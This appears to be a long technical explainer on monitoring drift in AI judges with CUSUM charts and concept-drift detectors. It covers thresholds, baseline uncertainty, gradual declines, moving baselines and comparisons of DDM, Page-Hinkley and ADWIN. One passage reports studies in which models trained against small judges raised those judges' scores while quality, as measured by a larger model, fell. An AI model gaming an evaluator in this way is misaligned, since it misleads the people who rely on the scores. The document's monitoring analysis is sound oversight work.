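Lorden proved that the CUSUM's worst-case delay is as short as possible in the limit as false alarms become extremely rare. In that limit, no monitor with average run length γ can have a worst-case delay much below

ln γ / D

where D is the average evidence per label after the change (0.0338 in the running example), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The CUSUM reaches this bound. George Moustakides strengthened the result in 1986 by proving that the CUSUM is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate, not only in the limit. Xie and colleagues note that his proof applies to a slightly modified version of the chart. No other monitor with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay.

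The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- The labels are independent of one another.
- The disagreement rate is constant before the change and constant after it.
- The change is sudden.
- The team knows both rates in advance.

Independence is a reasonable assumption when items are chosen at random, although a single careless reviewer who labels a whole batch could violate it. The assumption of a sudden change fails whenever a judge gets worse gradually. The other two assumptions, a known baseline and a known amount of drift, also fail in practice, because a team has to estimate the first and can only guess the second.

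Misjudging the size of the drift matters little. The points version is designed for a rise to 25%. If the rate rises only to 20%, it takes an average of 371 labels to raise an alarm, compared with about 320 for a CUSUM designed for that rise. If the rate jumps to 35%, it takes 48 labels instead of about 43. Designing for the smaller change is safer, because a CUSUM designed for a rise to 20% would need only about 130 labels to detect a rise to 25%, about ten more than one designed for 25%.

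The loss is much larger when the drifted rate is below the break-even point. If disagreement rises to 17.5%, the score still tends to fall, and the points version raises an alarm only after a chance run of disagreements, which takes 1,060 labels on average. Wang and Xie describe two ways to cover a wider range of changes. One is to run several CUSUMs side by side, each set for a different change. The other, the generalised likelihood ratio, searches over possible drifted rates, which takes more computation. With 50 labels a week, both methods are practical to compute.

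### What rarer false alarms cost

To choose a threshold, the team needs to know how the average run length and the delay depend on it. The statistician David Siegmund published a good approximation in 1985. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* gives it for normally distributed measurements and uses it mainly because it is simple. Applied to the log-likelihood score in the running example, it becomes

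average run length ≈ (e<sup>B</sup> − B − 1) / 0.0298

mean delay ≈ (e<sup>−B</sup> + B − 1) / 0.0338

The denominators are the average fall per label at baseline and the average climb per label after the rise. B is slightly higher than the threshold b because the score usually jumps past it. Siegmund's correction for this overshoot is 1.166 times the standard deviation of a single step, or about 0.26 here.

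Two years at 50 labels a week is 5,200 labels. Setting the average run length to 5,200 gives B = 5.08, so the threshold is about 4.8. The mean delay is (0.006 + 5.08 − 1)/0.0338, or about 121 labels, which takes 2.4 weeks.

Wald's identity (the mean total equals the mean number of steps times the mean step) explains the delay formula. A score that gains an average of 0.0338 per label needs about 150 labels on average to reach 5.08. The floor at zero shortens this delay by about 30 labels, because agreements can't push the score below it.

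An exact calculation gives almost the same answer. The points version has only 37 possible scores below its threshold, so its run length can be calculated with a Markov chain, the method Saccucci and colleagues use. Starting from zero at baseline, it averages 5,133 labels before a false alarm. After a jump to 25%, it averages 121 labels before an alarm.

The CUSUM can now be compared with the weekly rules at the same false-alarm rate. In this table, each CUSUM is set for the change in its own column:

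| Average run length | Delay to 25%: weekly rule | Delay to 25%: CUSUM | Delay to 20%: weekly rule | Delay to 20%: CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 weeks | 2.0 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 5.4 weeks | 4.3 weeks |
| 76 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 9.0 weeks | 5.8 weeks |
| 189 weeks | 4.0 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 16.5 weeks | 7.6 weeks |
| about 510 weeks | 6.1 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 32 weeks | 9.7 weeks |

If the team can tolerate a false alarm every eight months, the CUSUM has almost no advantage for the larger change. Updating its score only at the end of each week would remove even that advantage, because it can delay detection by up to a week. But the CUSUM's advantage is large when false alarms must be rare or the change is small. In the bottom row, the weekly rule takes more than seven months to detect a five-point rise, while the CUSUM takes about ten weeks.

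The number of labels also matters. With one false alarm in two years, the mean delays after a sudden change are:

| Labels per week | Rise to 20% | Rise to 25% | Rise to 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 175 labels (17.5 weeks) | 77 labels (7.7 weeks) | 30 labels (3.0 weeks) |
| 25 | 254 labels (10.2 weeks) | 101 labels (4.1 weeks) | 38 labels (1.5 weeks) |
| 50 | 321 labels (6.4 weeks) | 121 labels (2.4 weeks) | 43 labels (0.9 weeks) |
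| 100 | 392 labels (3.9 weeks) | 141 labels (1.4 weeks) | 49 labels (0.5 weeks) |

A team with only 10 labels a week has fewer chances for a false alarm in two years, so it can use a lower threshold. It therefore needs fewer labels to detect the same change than a team with more labels a week, but it still waits much longer in calendar time. Going from 10 labels a week to 50 cuts the delay for a ten-point rise by about two-thirds.

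Making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. The average run length grows roughly as e<sup>B</sup>, while the delay grows in proportion to B, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length. At 50 labels a week, the mean delay in detecting the ten-point rise is 101 labels with one false alarm a year, 121 with one every two years, and 167 with one every ten years. Each doubling of the run length adds about 20 labels, or less than three working days of labelling. For most teams, accepting frequent false alarms to get faster detection would be a mistake.

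Smaller changes take more labels to detect. For a modest rise of size d from a baseline rate p, the average evidence per label is roughly d²/(2p(1 − p)), so a rise half as large gives about a quarter of the evidence. In the running example, the evidence per label falls from 0.0338 for a ten-point rise to 0.0090 for a five-point rise. With the same threshold, the delay would be almost four times as long. The increase in the table is smaller, from 121 labels to 321, because the steps are also smaller at baseline, so false alarms build up more slowly and the threshold can be lowered from 4.8 to 3.7.

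### Why the simplest guarantee is too cautious

Many descriptions of the CUSUM give the simpler rule that the average run length is at least e<sup>b</sup>. The rule holds without approximation whenever the baseline is known. A team that used it to get a run length of 5,200 labels would set the threshold at ln 5,200 = 8.56. Its mean delay would be about 230 labels, nearly twice as long as necessary, and its false alarms would actually come about 87 years apart.

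The proof in Wang and Xie explains the gap. It divides the CUSUM's path into cycles. Each cycle starts at zero and ends when the score returns to zero or crosses the threshold. The average run length is the mean length of a cycle divided by the probability that a cycle ends by crossing the threshold. The simple rule assumes that each cycle lasts only one label and that this probability equals its upper bound, e<sup>−b</sup>.

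Neither is close to the truth in the running example. At baseline, an attempt lasts three to four labels on average. Most attempts end almost immediately, even after drift has begun. At the threshold of 4.8, the simple rule allows for a success rate of about 1 in 120 per attempt, but the actual rate is below 1 in 1,000. Together, the longer attempts and the lower success rate make the true run length about 40 times longer than the guarantee.

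Lorden's formula for the best possible delay gives a misleading figure for the same reason. For a run length of 5,200, ln γ/D is about 253 labels, more than double the CUSUM's delay. The bound holds only in the limit of extremely rare false alarms, so the CUSUM can beat it here. The formula shows how delay scales, but it is unsuitable for planning a labelling budget.

### An uncertain baseline

All these calculations assume that the judge's baseline disagreement rate is exactly 15%. If the team estimated it from 200 labels, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. If the true rate is one standard error higher, at 17.5%, the points version raises a false alarm every 1,060 labels on average, or every 21 weeks instead of every two years. There is about a one-in-six chance that the estimate is too low by at least that much.

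Setting the baseline too high makes the monitor slower to detect a rise. If the true baseline is 12.5%, false alarms come about 17 years apart, but a ten-point rise takes 189 labels to detect instead of 121. A team that sees no alarms for years might therefore have a monitor that is less sensitive than the team thinks.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found the same problem in simulations with normally distributed data. They set a CUSUM to have an average run length of 100, then estimated its baseline from past observations. The actual average varied substantially from one baseline sample to another, even with 1,000 past observations.

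Gandy and Kvaløy solve this by raising the threshold. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the baseline data and re-estimates the baseline from each. This shows how far the threshold might be off, and the team adds enough margin that the run length meets its target in, say, 90% of cases. They found that the extra delay was modest.

The cost is higher in the running example, because the change to be detected is small compared with the noise in a single label. The table below applies a simplified version of their guarantee to the points version. It sets the threshold so that false alarms are at least two years apart unless the true baseline is above the upper limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval:

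| Labels used for the baseline | Run length if the true rate is one standard error higher | Threshold with the 90% guarantee | Mean delay after a rise to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21 weeks | 69 points | 5.0 weeks |
| 1,000 | 47 weeks | 47 points | 3.2 weeks |
| Baseline known exactly | 103 weeks | 37 points | 2.4 weeks |

A small baseline sample can double the delay. Labelling 800 more items before launch would take as much labelling as 16 weeks of monitoring, but the team would benefit for as long as it kept the judge. Anthropic's researchers labelled 40 transcripts to choose a judge for Bloom. With a baseline of that size, the standard error would be 5.6 points, and a ten-point rise would be hard to distinguish from an error in the baseline estimate.

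Zwetsloot and Woodall found that estimation error made the false-alarm rate vary most for Shewhart charts, less for CUSUMs and least for EWMA charts. Errors in the estimated standard deviation caused almost all of the variation for Shewhart charts, while CUSUM and EWMA charts were also sensitive to errors in the estimated mean. For yes/no labels, the disagreement rate determines both the mean and the standard deviation, so this ranking may not hold for a judge.

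Another option is a self-starting CUSUM, which updates its baseline estimate with every new observation and so needs only a short warm-up. In *CUSUM Average Run Length*, Lombard and Hawkins (2019) defend this approach, noting that a chart with a plugged-in baseline needs many hundreds of observations before it behaves as designed, while a self-starting chart has exactly the intended average run length from the beginning. But they add that a fully satisfactory version exists only for normally distributed data. If an AI judge drifts early, that drift may also become part of the baseline.

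Lombard and Hawkins disagree with researchers who judge a chart by its performance after one particular baseline sample. In their view, a team that restarts correctly collects fresh warm-up data after every alarm, so good and bad baselines average out over many restarts. Gandy and Kvaløy reply, in effect, that people usually keep the same baseline for a long time, even after an alarm.

For AI judges, Gandy and Kvaløy's assumption is more realistic. A team normally validates a judge once and then monitors it against that result for months. If a false alarm is expected only every two years, the team might replace the judge before ever restarting the chart, so it would keep whatever baseline it happened to draw the first time.

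## When the decline is gradual

The CUSUM delays so far assume the disagreement rate rises all at once. In the other version of the running example, the rate climbs from 15% to 25% by half a percentage point a week. Monitors work less well on this slow climb, but it is also less certain that real judges decline this way.

### Do judges decline gradually?

A judge model with fixed weights doesn't change over time. It may score the same item differently because of random sampling, but the baseline already includes that noise. When a provider or a team replaces the model, the judge's behaviour changes in one step.

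Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured several such steps by having old and new versions of the same judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. The new Gemma model seemed slightly stricter, though the difference on the main set of proposals could have been chance. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. GPT-5.5 was about 0.7 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4. Since the shifts differ in direction and size, there is little reason to expect a series of updates to add up to a steady slope.

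A slow decline would therefore have to come from changing items, systems optimised against the judge, or changing human standards. There is only a little evidence on each.

The best evidence on items comes from Singh and colleagues' study of judges trained on older models' answers. On questions the judges had not seen in training, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on newer models' answers in mathematics, and 0.1 to 1.8 points lower on a broader set of subjects. The same models without judge training also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points in mathematics, so part of the decline probably occurred because the newer answers were harder to judge. The study compared two groups of models rather than tracking accuracy over time. The older models solved 17–26% of the mathematics problems and the newer ones 42–50%, so the results can't show whether accuracy falls smoothly as answers improve. The study also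 measured accuracy against known correct answers rather than human verdicts.

Optimising a system against a judge can produce a continuous decline. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to earn high scores from small judges and used a larger model as the standard of quality. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the scores they gave kept rising during training while the larger model's scores began to fall.

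The decline can also be fast. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems in more varied ways, as measured by an AI judge. Variety fell by 18% over the training run according to that judge, but by 38% according to a second judge that was not used in training. The second judge's scores were higher than the first's before training but lower within the first few steps. A team that released the model only after training would see the whole change as a single jump in its weekly labels. A gradual change is more likely if a team adjusts its product every week and keeps whichever version the judge prefers, but neither study tested that. Both studies also used another model as the standard, not people.

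Human standards could change slowly too, but the study by Zhang and colleagues gives little support for a steady trend. Of the researchers who rated the same idea twice, the middle half waited between 9 and 35 days. If their standards had been moving steadily, those who waited longer should have changed their ratings more, but the length of the gap had no significant effect. Neither did the raters' seniority or the quality of the ideas they had just read. They also gave qualities such as originality and clarity about the same importance each time. With only 63 raters and two rounds, though, the study could easily have missed a slow trend.

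Observing a slow decline directly would require comparing one judge with fresh human labels for months, and none of these studies did that. Tests of monitors also leave out slow declines. Li tested two real changes of judge and one simulated change, each of which happened at a single point in the stream. Because sudden changes are well documented and gradual ones are plausible but largely unmeasured, it makes sense for a team to design its monitor for jumps first, then check that it would also catch a gradual change.

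### The slow climb in the running example

When the CUSUM is set to detect a 25% disagreement rate, its score rises on average only once the actual rate passes 19.7%. If the rate increases by half a percentage point a week, that takes 9.4 weeks. Until then, the score keeps falling back to its floor of zero, which erases the evidence accumulated so far.

After the break-even point, the score climbs faster each week because the disagreement rate is still rising. Ignoring noise, the score t weeks after break-even is about

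50 × 0.636 × 0.005 × t²/2 = 0.0795t²

where 50 is the number of labels a week, 0.636 is the difference between the steps for a disagreement (+0.511) and an agreement (−0.125), and 0.005 is the weekly rise in the disagreement rate. The score reaches a threshold of 5 when t is 7.9 weeks, or about 17 weeks after the climb began. By then the disagreement rate is almost 24%.

This approximation is too pessimistic as an average, because real scores fluctuate and a run of disagreements can set off the alarm long before the expected score reaches the threshold. In week 5, when the disagreement rate is 17.5%, the chance of an alarm is already about 5% each week. If we approximate the score's path by a continuous random walk, with the threshold set for one false alarm every two years, the mean time to an alarm is about 11 weeks, when the disagreement rate is a little over 20%.

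The gradual climb takes 11 weeks to detect, more than four times as long as the 2.4 weeks needed to detect a jump to 25%. If the judge scores 100,000 items a week, the climb produces about 30,000 more disagreements before detection than the baseline rate would, compared with about 24,000 more for the jump. The totals are this close because the climb adds few disagreements in its early weeks.

### Why extra labels help less

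A monitor designed for a steady climb could start collecting evidence from the first week. Suppose it knows that the disagreement rate rises by c a week from a baseline of p, and that humans label n items a week. After s weeks, the rate is cs above the baseline. The evidence from one label is roughly the square of that excess divided by 2p(1 − p), as with a small jump. Adding up the evidence over t weeks gives

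total evidence ≈ nc²t³ / (6p(1 − p))

The evidence grows with the cube of time because the squared excess grows with s², and summing s² over the weeks gives t³/3. Setting the total equal to a threshold b and solving for t gives the delay:

t ≈ (6p(1 − p)b / (nc²))<sup>1/3</sup>

With 50 labels a week, a climb of half a point a week and a threshold of 5, this is about 14.5 weeks. Like the 17-week figure, this approximation ignores noise. It also treats the label variance as constant, although it rises with the disagreement rate.

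Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, derived the same cube-root rule for groups of sensors on machines that wear out gradually, such as aircraft engines. They also proved that, as false alarms become extremely rare, no monitor can have a much shorter worst-case delay. Their proof assumes normally distributed measurements and a known baseline.

Because the delay shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labels, doubling them from 50 to 100 a week cuts it by only about a fifth, from 14.5 weeks to 11.5. Halving it would take eight times as many labels, or 400 a week. For a jump, doubling the labels cuts the CUSUM's mean delay from 2.4 weeks to 1.4. In a slow climb, the early labels contain almost no evidence, however many there are, so the delay is mostly the time the change takes to grow.

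A slower climb takes longer to detect, but the monitor catches it at a lower disagreement rate. If the rate rose by a quarter of a point a week instead of half a point, the delay would be about 59% longer, for a total of 23 weeks. By then the disagreement rate would have risen by 5.8 points, compared with 7.3 for the faster climb.

The following table gives the expected evidence in each case, again ignoring noise. The last column uses the exact evidence per label instead of the cube rule.

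| Weeks since the climb began | Disagreement rate | CUSUM set for 25% | CUSUM set for 20% | Monitor that knows the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.03 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 22.5% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 25% | 9.0 | 10.0 | 11.6 |

The CUSUM set for 25% is still near zero at week 10. The one set for 20% performs much more like the monitor that is given the slope, so a team can get most of the benefit of that information by changing only the two step sizes.

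### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to set the CUSUM for a smaller change. A CUSUM set for a disagreement rate of 20% adds 0.288 for each disagreement and subtracts 0.061 for each agreement, so its expected score starts to climb when the rate passes 17.4%, in the fifth week. It also needs a threshold of only 3.7 to keep false alarms to one every two years. Without noise, it would raise an alarm after 14 weeks instead of 17.

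The gain is much smaller with noise included. The table below compares mean delays for the jump and the climb. For the climb, the CUSUM delays come from the random-walk approximation, and the weekly rules' delays come from binomial probabilities.

| Monitor | Average run length | Mean delay: jump to 25% | Mean delay: slow climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 14 of 50 in one week | 76 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 11.4 weeks |
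| Alarm at 15 of 50 in one week | 189 weeks | 4.0 weeks | 14.5 weeks |
| CUSUM set for 25% | about 103 weeks | 2.4 weeks | about 11 weeks |
| CUSUM set for 20% | about 103 weeks | 2.6 weeks | about 10.5 weeks |

Retuning the CUSUM shortens the average delay by only about half a week. The rule of 14 disagreements in a week is nearly as fast as the CUSUMs, although it raises false alarms more often. The monitors differ less when the disagreement rate climbs gradually than when it jumps, because most of the delay during a climb comes from waiting for the rate to rise, and that wait is about the same for all of them.

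Setting the CUSUM for 20% is still worthwhile because it catches the jump almost as quickly and a lasting rise to only 20% about a week sooner. But it makes a good baseline estimate more important. If the true baseline is 17.5% instead of 15%, the score climbs slightly even without drift, and false alarms come about every 17 weeks, compared with 21 for the CUSUM set for 25%. Setting the CUSUM for an even smaller change would make this problem worse.

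Another option is to run several CUSUMs at once, for example for rises to 20%, 25% and 35%. False-alarm rates roughly add, so each of the three would need an average run length of about six years to keep the combined average near two years. The CUSUM set for 25% would then need about 32 more labels to detect a jump. That delay would be reasonable if the team had no idea how large a change to expect. For the slow climb alone, a single CUSUM set for 20% is sufficient and simpler.

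An adaptive CUSUM doesn't require choosing a shift size in advance. It estimates the new disagreement rate from recent labels and updates its step sizes to match. Wang and Xie trace the first version to a paper from 2000. The generalised likelihood ratio test, or GLR, is more thorough because it searches over every possible start date and new rate. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025) compared an adaptive CUSUM with a GLR chart and found that they performed about equally well when only the average changed. The GLR chart was slightly better for large shifts but needed more computation and tuning. No chart was best in every case. These comparisons used sudden shifts, so they don't show which chart is better when the disagreement rate rises gradually.

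Cao and colleagues adapted the GLR to slopes. For each possible start date, it finds the straight line from the baseline that best fits the later data:

estimated slope = Σ s·y<sub>s</sub> / Σ s²

Here y<sub>s</sub> is the amount by which the disagreement rate exceeds the baseline s weeks after the assumed start. The formula gives later weeks more weight because a real climb would be easiest to see then. The test then measures how much better the line fits than a constant baseline, and raises an alarm if the evidence for the best start date is strong enough.

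Cao and colleagues warn against monitoring the change from one week to the next, because subtracting one noisy measurement from another doubles the variance. In the running example, monitoring weekly changes would turn a steady climb into a constant increase of half a point, but with a standard error of about seven points. In Cao and colleagues' engine data, a rising trend that was visible in the original readings almost disappeared after they took differences.

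In their simulations with 100 sensors, the slope test was not significantly faster than tests designed for a sudden shift, because those tests lose little evidence when the climb is steady. A GLR for sudden shifts looks for the period in which the average is most clearly above the baseline. In a steady climb, that period is the last two-thirds, which contains 8/9 of the evidence available to a test given the true slope. Under the cube-root rule, losing a ninth of the evidence lengthens the delay by only about 4%, or less than a week in the running example.

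The slope test dates the start of the change much more accurately than a test for sudden shifts, which tends to place the start about a third of the way into the climb. After a 15-week climb, that estimate would be about five weeks late. Cao and colleagues also found much larger dating errors with the tests for sudden shifts. A team that needs the start date to recheck old verdicts or find out what changed at the time could keep its ordinary CUSUM for raising the alarm and fit a slope to the saved labels afterwards.

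A GLR often searches only a recent window of data to save computation. For a slope test, the window must be longer than the expected delay, which means at least 15 weeks in the running example. At 50 labels a week, the search hardly needs a limit, because a year produces only 2,600 verdicts.

Real declines may not follow a straight line. Xie and colleagues note that data often keep changing after the change point, as when a power grid passes through several temporary phases after a line fails. A judge's disagreement rate might rise in small steps or level off. A CUSUM set for a modest change doesn't depend on the exact shape of the decline, which is another reason to prefer it for routine use.

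### How a moving baseline hides a slow decline

All these methods compare new labels with a fixed baseline. A team might prefer to update the baseline regularly, because items and guidelines change and old labels seem out of date. If the judge is declining slowly, each update makes part of the decline look normal.

Suppose that the team in the running example compares each week's labels with the average of the previous eight weeks. During the climb, the middle of those eight weeks is 4.5 weeks before the current one. At half a point a week, the current rate is therefore only 2.25 points above the baseline:

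| Week | True disagreement rate | Average of the previous eight weeks | Apparent rise | Rise above the original 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 17.75% | 2.25 points | 5 points |
| 15 | 22.5% | 20.25% | 2.25 points | 7.5 points |
| 20 | 25% | 22.75% | 2.25 points | 10 points |
| 28 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 10 points |

The apparent rise never gets larger, however long the disagreement rate keeps climbing. The expected score of the CUSUM set for 25% starts to increase only when the apparent rise exceeds 4.7 points, so only a chance run of disagreements can trigger an alarm here. If the apparent rise held at 2.5 points, slightly more than in this case, such an alarm would take 21 weeks on average. By week 28, the baseline itself has reached 25%, so the monitor no longer registers a disagreement rate of 25% as a rise.

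If the rate climbs steadily by c a week and the baseline comes from the previous L weeks, the current rate exceeds the baseline by c(L + 1)/2. The window would have to cover about 18 weeks before this CUSUM's expected score rose at all. A longer window takes longer to absorb the decline, but it will eventually absorb it once the rate levels off.

A monitor can pass many tests that use sudden changes and still miss a slow climb. After a jump from 15% to 25%, the rate exceeds the eight-week baseline by ten points in the first week and 8.75 points in the second. The CUSUM will usually raise an alarm before the baseline has absorbed much of the jump. Detectors that choose the length of their own comparison window can also miss slow climbs.

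Less obvious procedures can also move the baseline. A team might revalidate its judge every quarter and accept it if agreement is no more than three points below the previous quarter's. If agreement fell by half a point a week, it would drop 6.5 points a quarter and fail the check. At a fifth of a point a week, it would drop 2.6 points a quarter and pass every time, despite falling more than ten points over a year. Restarting a CUSUM with a new baseline after each alarm judged false carries the same risk if the alarm was real.

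Li's monitor avoids the problem by computing its baseline once, before monitoring starts, from a fixed set of items with fixed human labels. But if human standards change for good reasons, Li notes, a gap between the judge and the old labels becomes weaker evidence that the judge has changed, and the team needs to refresh the labels. Xie also points to research on groups of AI agents which suggests that fixed baselines may be inadequate when the monitored systems learn or adapt.

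For an AI judge, the original baseline should still be the default, because the team accepted the judge based on that disagreement rate. Setting a new baseline is reasonable after a deliberate change, such as a revised labelling guideline or a new judge, but not simply because time has passed. The team should also keep the original figure and compare each proposed baseline with it. In the running example, the average for weeks 9 to 16 is 21.25%. That is four points above the average for the previous eight weeks, a rise that could be mistaken for noise, but more than six points above the original 15%, which is about 3.5 times the standard error of the eight-week average.

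## Concept-drift detectors from machine learning

A CUSUM needs a known baseline and a guess at the size of the change. Machine-learning researchers have developed detectors that usually need neither. These detectors look for concept drift, a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct answers, which causes a model trained on old data to make more mistakes. Most of them monitor the model's error stream, which has a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one. For an AI judge, the prediction is the judge's verdict and the correct answer is the human label, so the error stream is the same sequence of disagreements that the CUSUM uses.

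Researchers distinguish real drift, where the correct answer for a given input changes, from virtual drift, where only the mix of inputs changes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) illustrates virtual drift with a weather model that learned from autumn data and then receives winter data. For a judge, a revised labelling guideline would cause real drift, and a new topic virtual drift. Strictly speaking, a provider that swaps the judge causes neither, because the model has changed and not the data. A detector that monitors only the error stream can't distinguish these three causes.

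### DDM and its relatives

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After i labels, DDM calculates the error rate so far, p<sub>i</sub>, and its standard error, s<sub>i</sub>. It saves the values of p<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>i</sub> from when their sum was lowest as p<sub>min</sub> and s<sub>min</sub>. It gives a warning when p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> reaches p<sub>min</sub> + 2s<sub>min</sub> and declares drift at p<sub>min</sub> + 3s<sub>min</sub>. DDM then retrains the model on the data that arrived since the warning and resets the statistics.

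Because p<sub>i</sub> averages every label since the last reset, a long healthy period dilutes the evidence of drift. Suppose the disagreement rate in the running example has been 15% for 500 labels. The standard error is 1.6 points, so the drift level is 19.8%. If the rate then jumps to 25%, the overall average climbs slowly, and p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> reaches the drift level after about 255 more labels. Detection takes about 390 labels if the jump follows 2,000 healthy labels, and about 570 if it follows 5,000, which is nearly two years of labelling. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes the same loss of sensitivity over long periods. RDDM, a later version of the detector, periodically discards old data to limit this loss.

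DDM can also raise a false alarm when the early labels happen to contain unusually few disagreements. If only one of the first 31 labels is a disagreement, the drift level is 12.7%, which is below the true baseline of 15%. An alarm is then almost certain as the average disagreement rate rises back toward the baseline. The chance of one disagreement or none in the first 31 labels is about 4%.

EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method, tracks the gaps between errors instead and is meant to detect gradual drift sooner. It adds the average gap to twice the gaps' standard deviation and signals drift when this total falls below 90% of its highest value so far. A 10% drop is small for such a noisy statistic. In the running example, collecting the first 50 gaps would take about 330 labels, and the total would still have a standard error of about 16%.

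HDDM replaces DDM's normal approximation with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray by chance without assuming a particular distribution. It has two versions, and according to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), HDDM-A suits sudden drift and HDDM-W suits gradual drift. HDDM-W uses a moving average that gives recent errors more weight.

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) adapts the EWMA chart into a detector called ECDD. It compares a moving average of recent errors with the average of all errors so far, and raises an alarm when the recent average is L standard deviations higher. The team using it chooses an average run length, and a formula converts this into L for the current error rate. ECDD needs no separate baseline sample because the long-run average serves as the baseline,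 but a slow decline in accuracy gradually raises that average too.

### Page-Hinkley as a CUSUM

The Page-Hinkley test is a CUSUM with different notation. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, write a version with a fixed baseline p<sub>0</sub> as

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + e<sub>t</sub> − p<sub>0</sub> − δ)

where e<sub>t</sub> is the latest value in the error stream and δ is a tolerance for small changes. The alarm threshold is λ. With p<sub>0</sub> = 0.15, δ = 0.047 and λ = 7.5, this is the CUSUM set for a rise to 25%, with every number divided by 0.636.

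River, a widely used Python library for data streams, has very different defaults, with δ = 0.005 and λ = 50. Minato and colleagues approximate the mean delay as λ divided by the rise in the error rate minus δ. For a ten-point rise, this is 50/0.095, or about 530 labels, compared with 121 for the CUSUM in the running example. False alarms would be more than 40 years apart if the team knew the baseline exactly, but few teams would accept such a long delay to make them that rare.

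River also replaces the fixed baseline with the running average of the whole stream, including labels from after the change. If the jump came after 500 healthy labels, the delay would grow to about 1,000 labels.

### ADWIN's adjustable window

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent labels and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by too much, ADWIN declares drift and drops the older labels. For n<sub>0</sub> older labels and n<sub>1</sub> newer ones, the gap must exceed

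ε = √(2σ²L/m) + 2L/(3m)

where 1/m = 1/n<sub>0</sub> + 1/n<sub>1</sub>, σ² is the variance of the labels in the window, and L = ln(2 ln(n<sub>0</sub> + n<sub>1</sub>)/δ). The confidence setting δ is unrelated to Page-Hinkley's tolerance. Its usual default is 0.002.

Now suppose the window contains 500 labels from before a jump to 25% and 500 from after it. The overall disagreement rate is 20%, so σ² is 0.16. With m = 250 and L = 8.84, the required gap is 0.106 + 0.024 = 0.130, or 13 points. The true gap is only 10 points, and the observed gap would exceed 13 points by chance about 12% of the time. ADWIN will therefore usually miss the change at this split, even with ten weeks of labels collected since the jump.

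The formula comes from a cautious bound, so ADWIN needs a large gap to detect drift. At a steady rate of 15%, it would require a gap of about 12 points between two sets of 500 labels, more than five times the standard error. Raising δ to 0.05 would reduce the 13-point requirement to ten.

The next table compares the detectors on the running example, ignoring noise. (With noise, the CUSUM's mean delay after the jump is 121 labels.) DDM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN use the settings above, with a running average for Page-Hinkley:

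| Detector | Jump after 500 healthy labels | Jump after 2,000 healthy labels | Slow climb after 2,000 healthy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM set for 25% | about 140 labels | about 140 labels | 17 weeks |
| DDM | about 255 labels | about 390 labels | 20 weeks |
| Page-Hinkley | about 1,000 labels | about 610 labels | 23 weeks |
| ADWIN | about 3,600 labels | about 440 labels | 25 weeks |

A longer healthy history slows DDM, which averages old and new labels together, but helps ADWIN, which compares them. With only 500 old labels, the gap ADWIN requires for an alarm can't fall much below 9.5 points, however many new labels arrive. Whether ADWIN ever raises an alarm would then depend largely on chance variation in those first 500.

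The table shows what a team would get by feeding 50 labels a week into a standard library with its default settings. It doesn't compare the methods at equal false-alarm rates, and the CUSUM has the advantage of a known baseline and a setting chosen for this exact jump.

### What the detectors offer

The main argument for these detectors is that a team rarely knows what drift will look like. Bifet and Gavaldà designed ADWIN (*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, 2007) so that users wouldn't have to guess how quickly the data might change. Its window of recent data grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. Users don't have to specify the new error rate, and ADWIN can also detect an improvement.

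Unlike a CUSUM score, ADWIN also estimates the current error rate. After ADWIN cuts the window, the average of the remaining labels shows roughly how often the judge now disagrees with people, which a team needs to know when deciding whether to replace the judge. Before the cut, though, the estimate can be badly wrong. In the example with 500 labels on each side of the jump, it would be 20% when the true rate was already 25%.

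These advantages matter most when labels are plentiful. A website that learns within seconds whether a user clicked on a prediction can use a detector that needs a thousand labels. A team with 50 labels a week would do better to accept the CUSUM's assumptions, especially since a wrong guess about the size of the change does little harm to detection.

### Tests on gradual drift

The most relevant recent comparison is by Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. They shuffled each of seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserted one change at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each type of drift. In the gradual version, the share of altered items rose steadily from zero to 100% over 500 to 2,500 items. In an error stream, this looks much like the running example's slow climb over 1,000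 labels.

They tested 14 detectors, choosing each one's settings on six datasets and testing it on the seventh. In one type of drift, all items from one class received the label of another. This is the closest to a change in human standards:

| Detector | Sudden changes detected | Gradual changes detected | Correct alarms, gradual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 21% | 78% | 6% |
| Page-Hinkley | 7% | 5% | 5% |
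| ADWIN | 47% | 27% | 5% |
| ECDD | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| HDDM-A | 45% | 11% | 5% |
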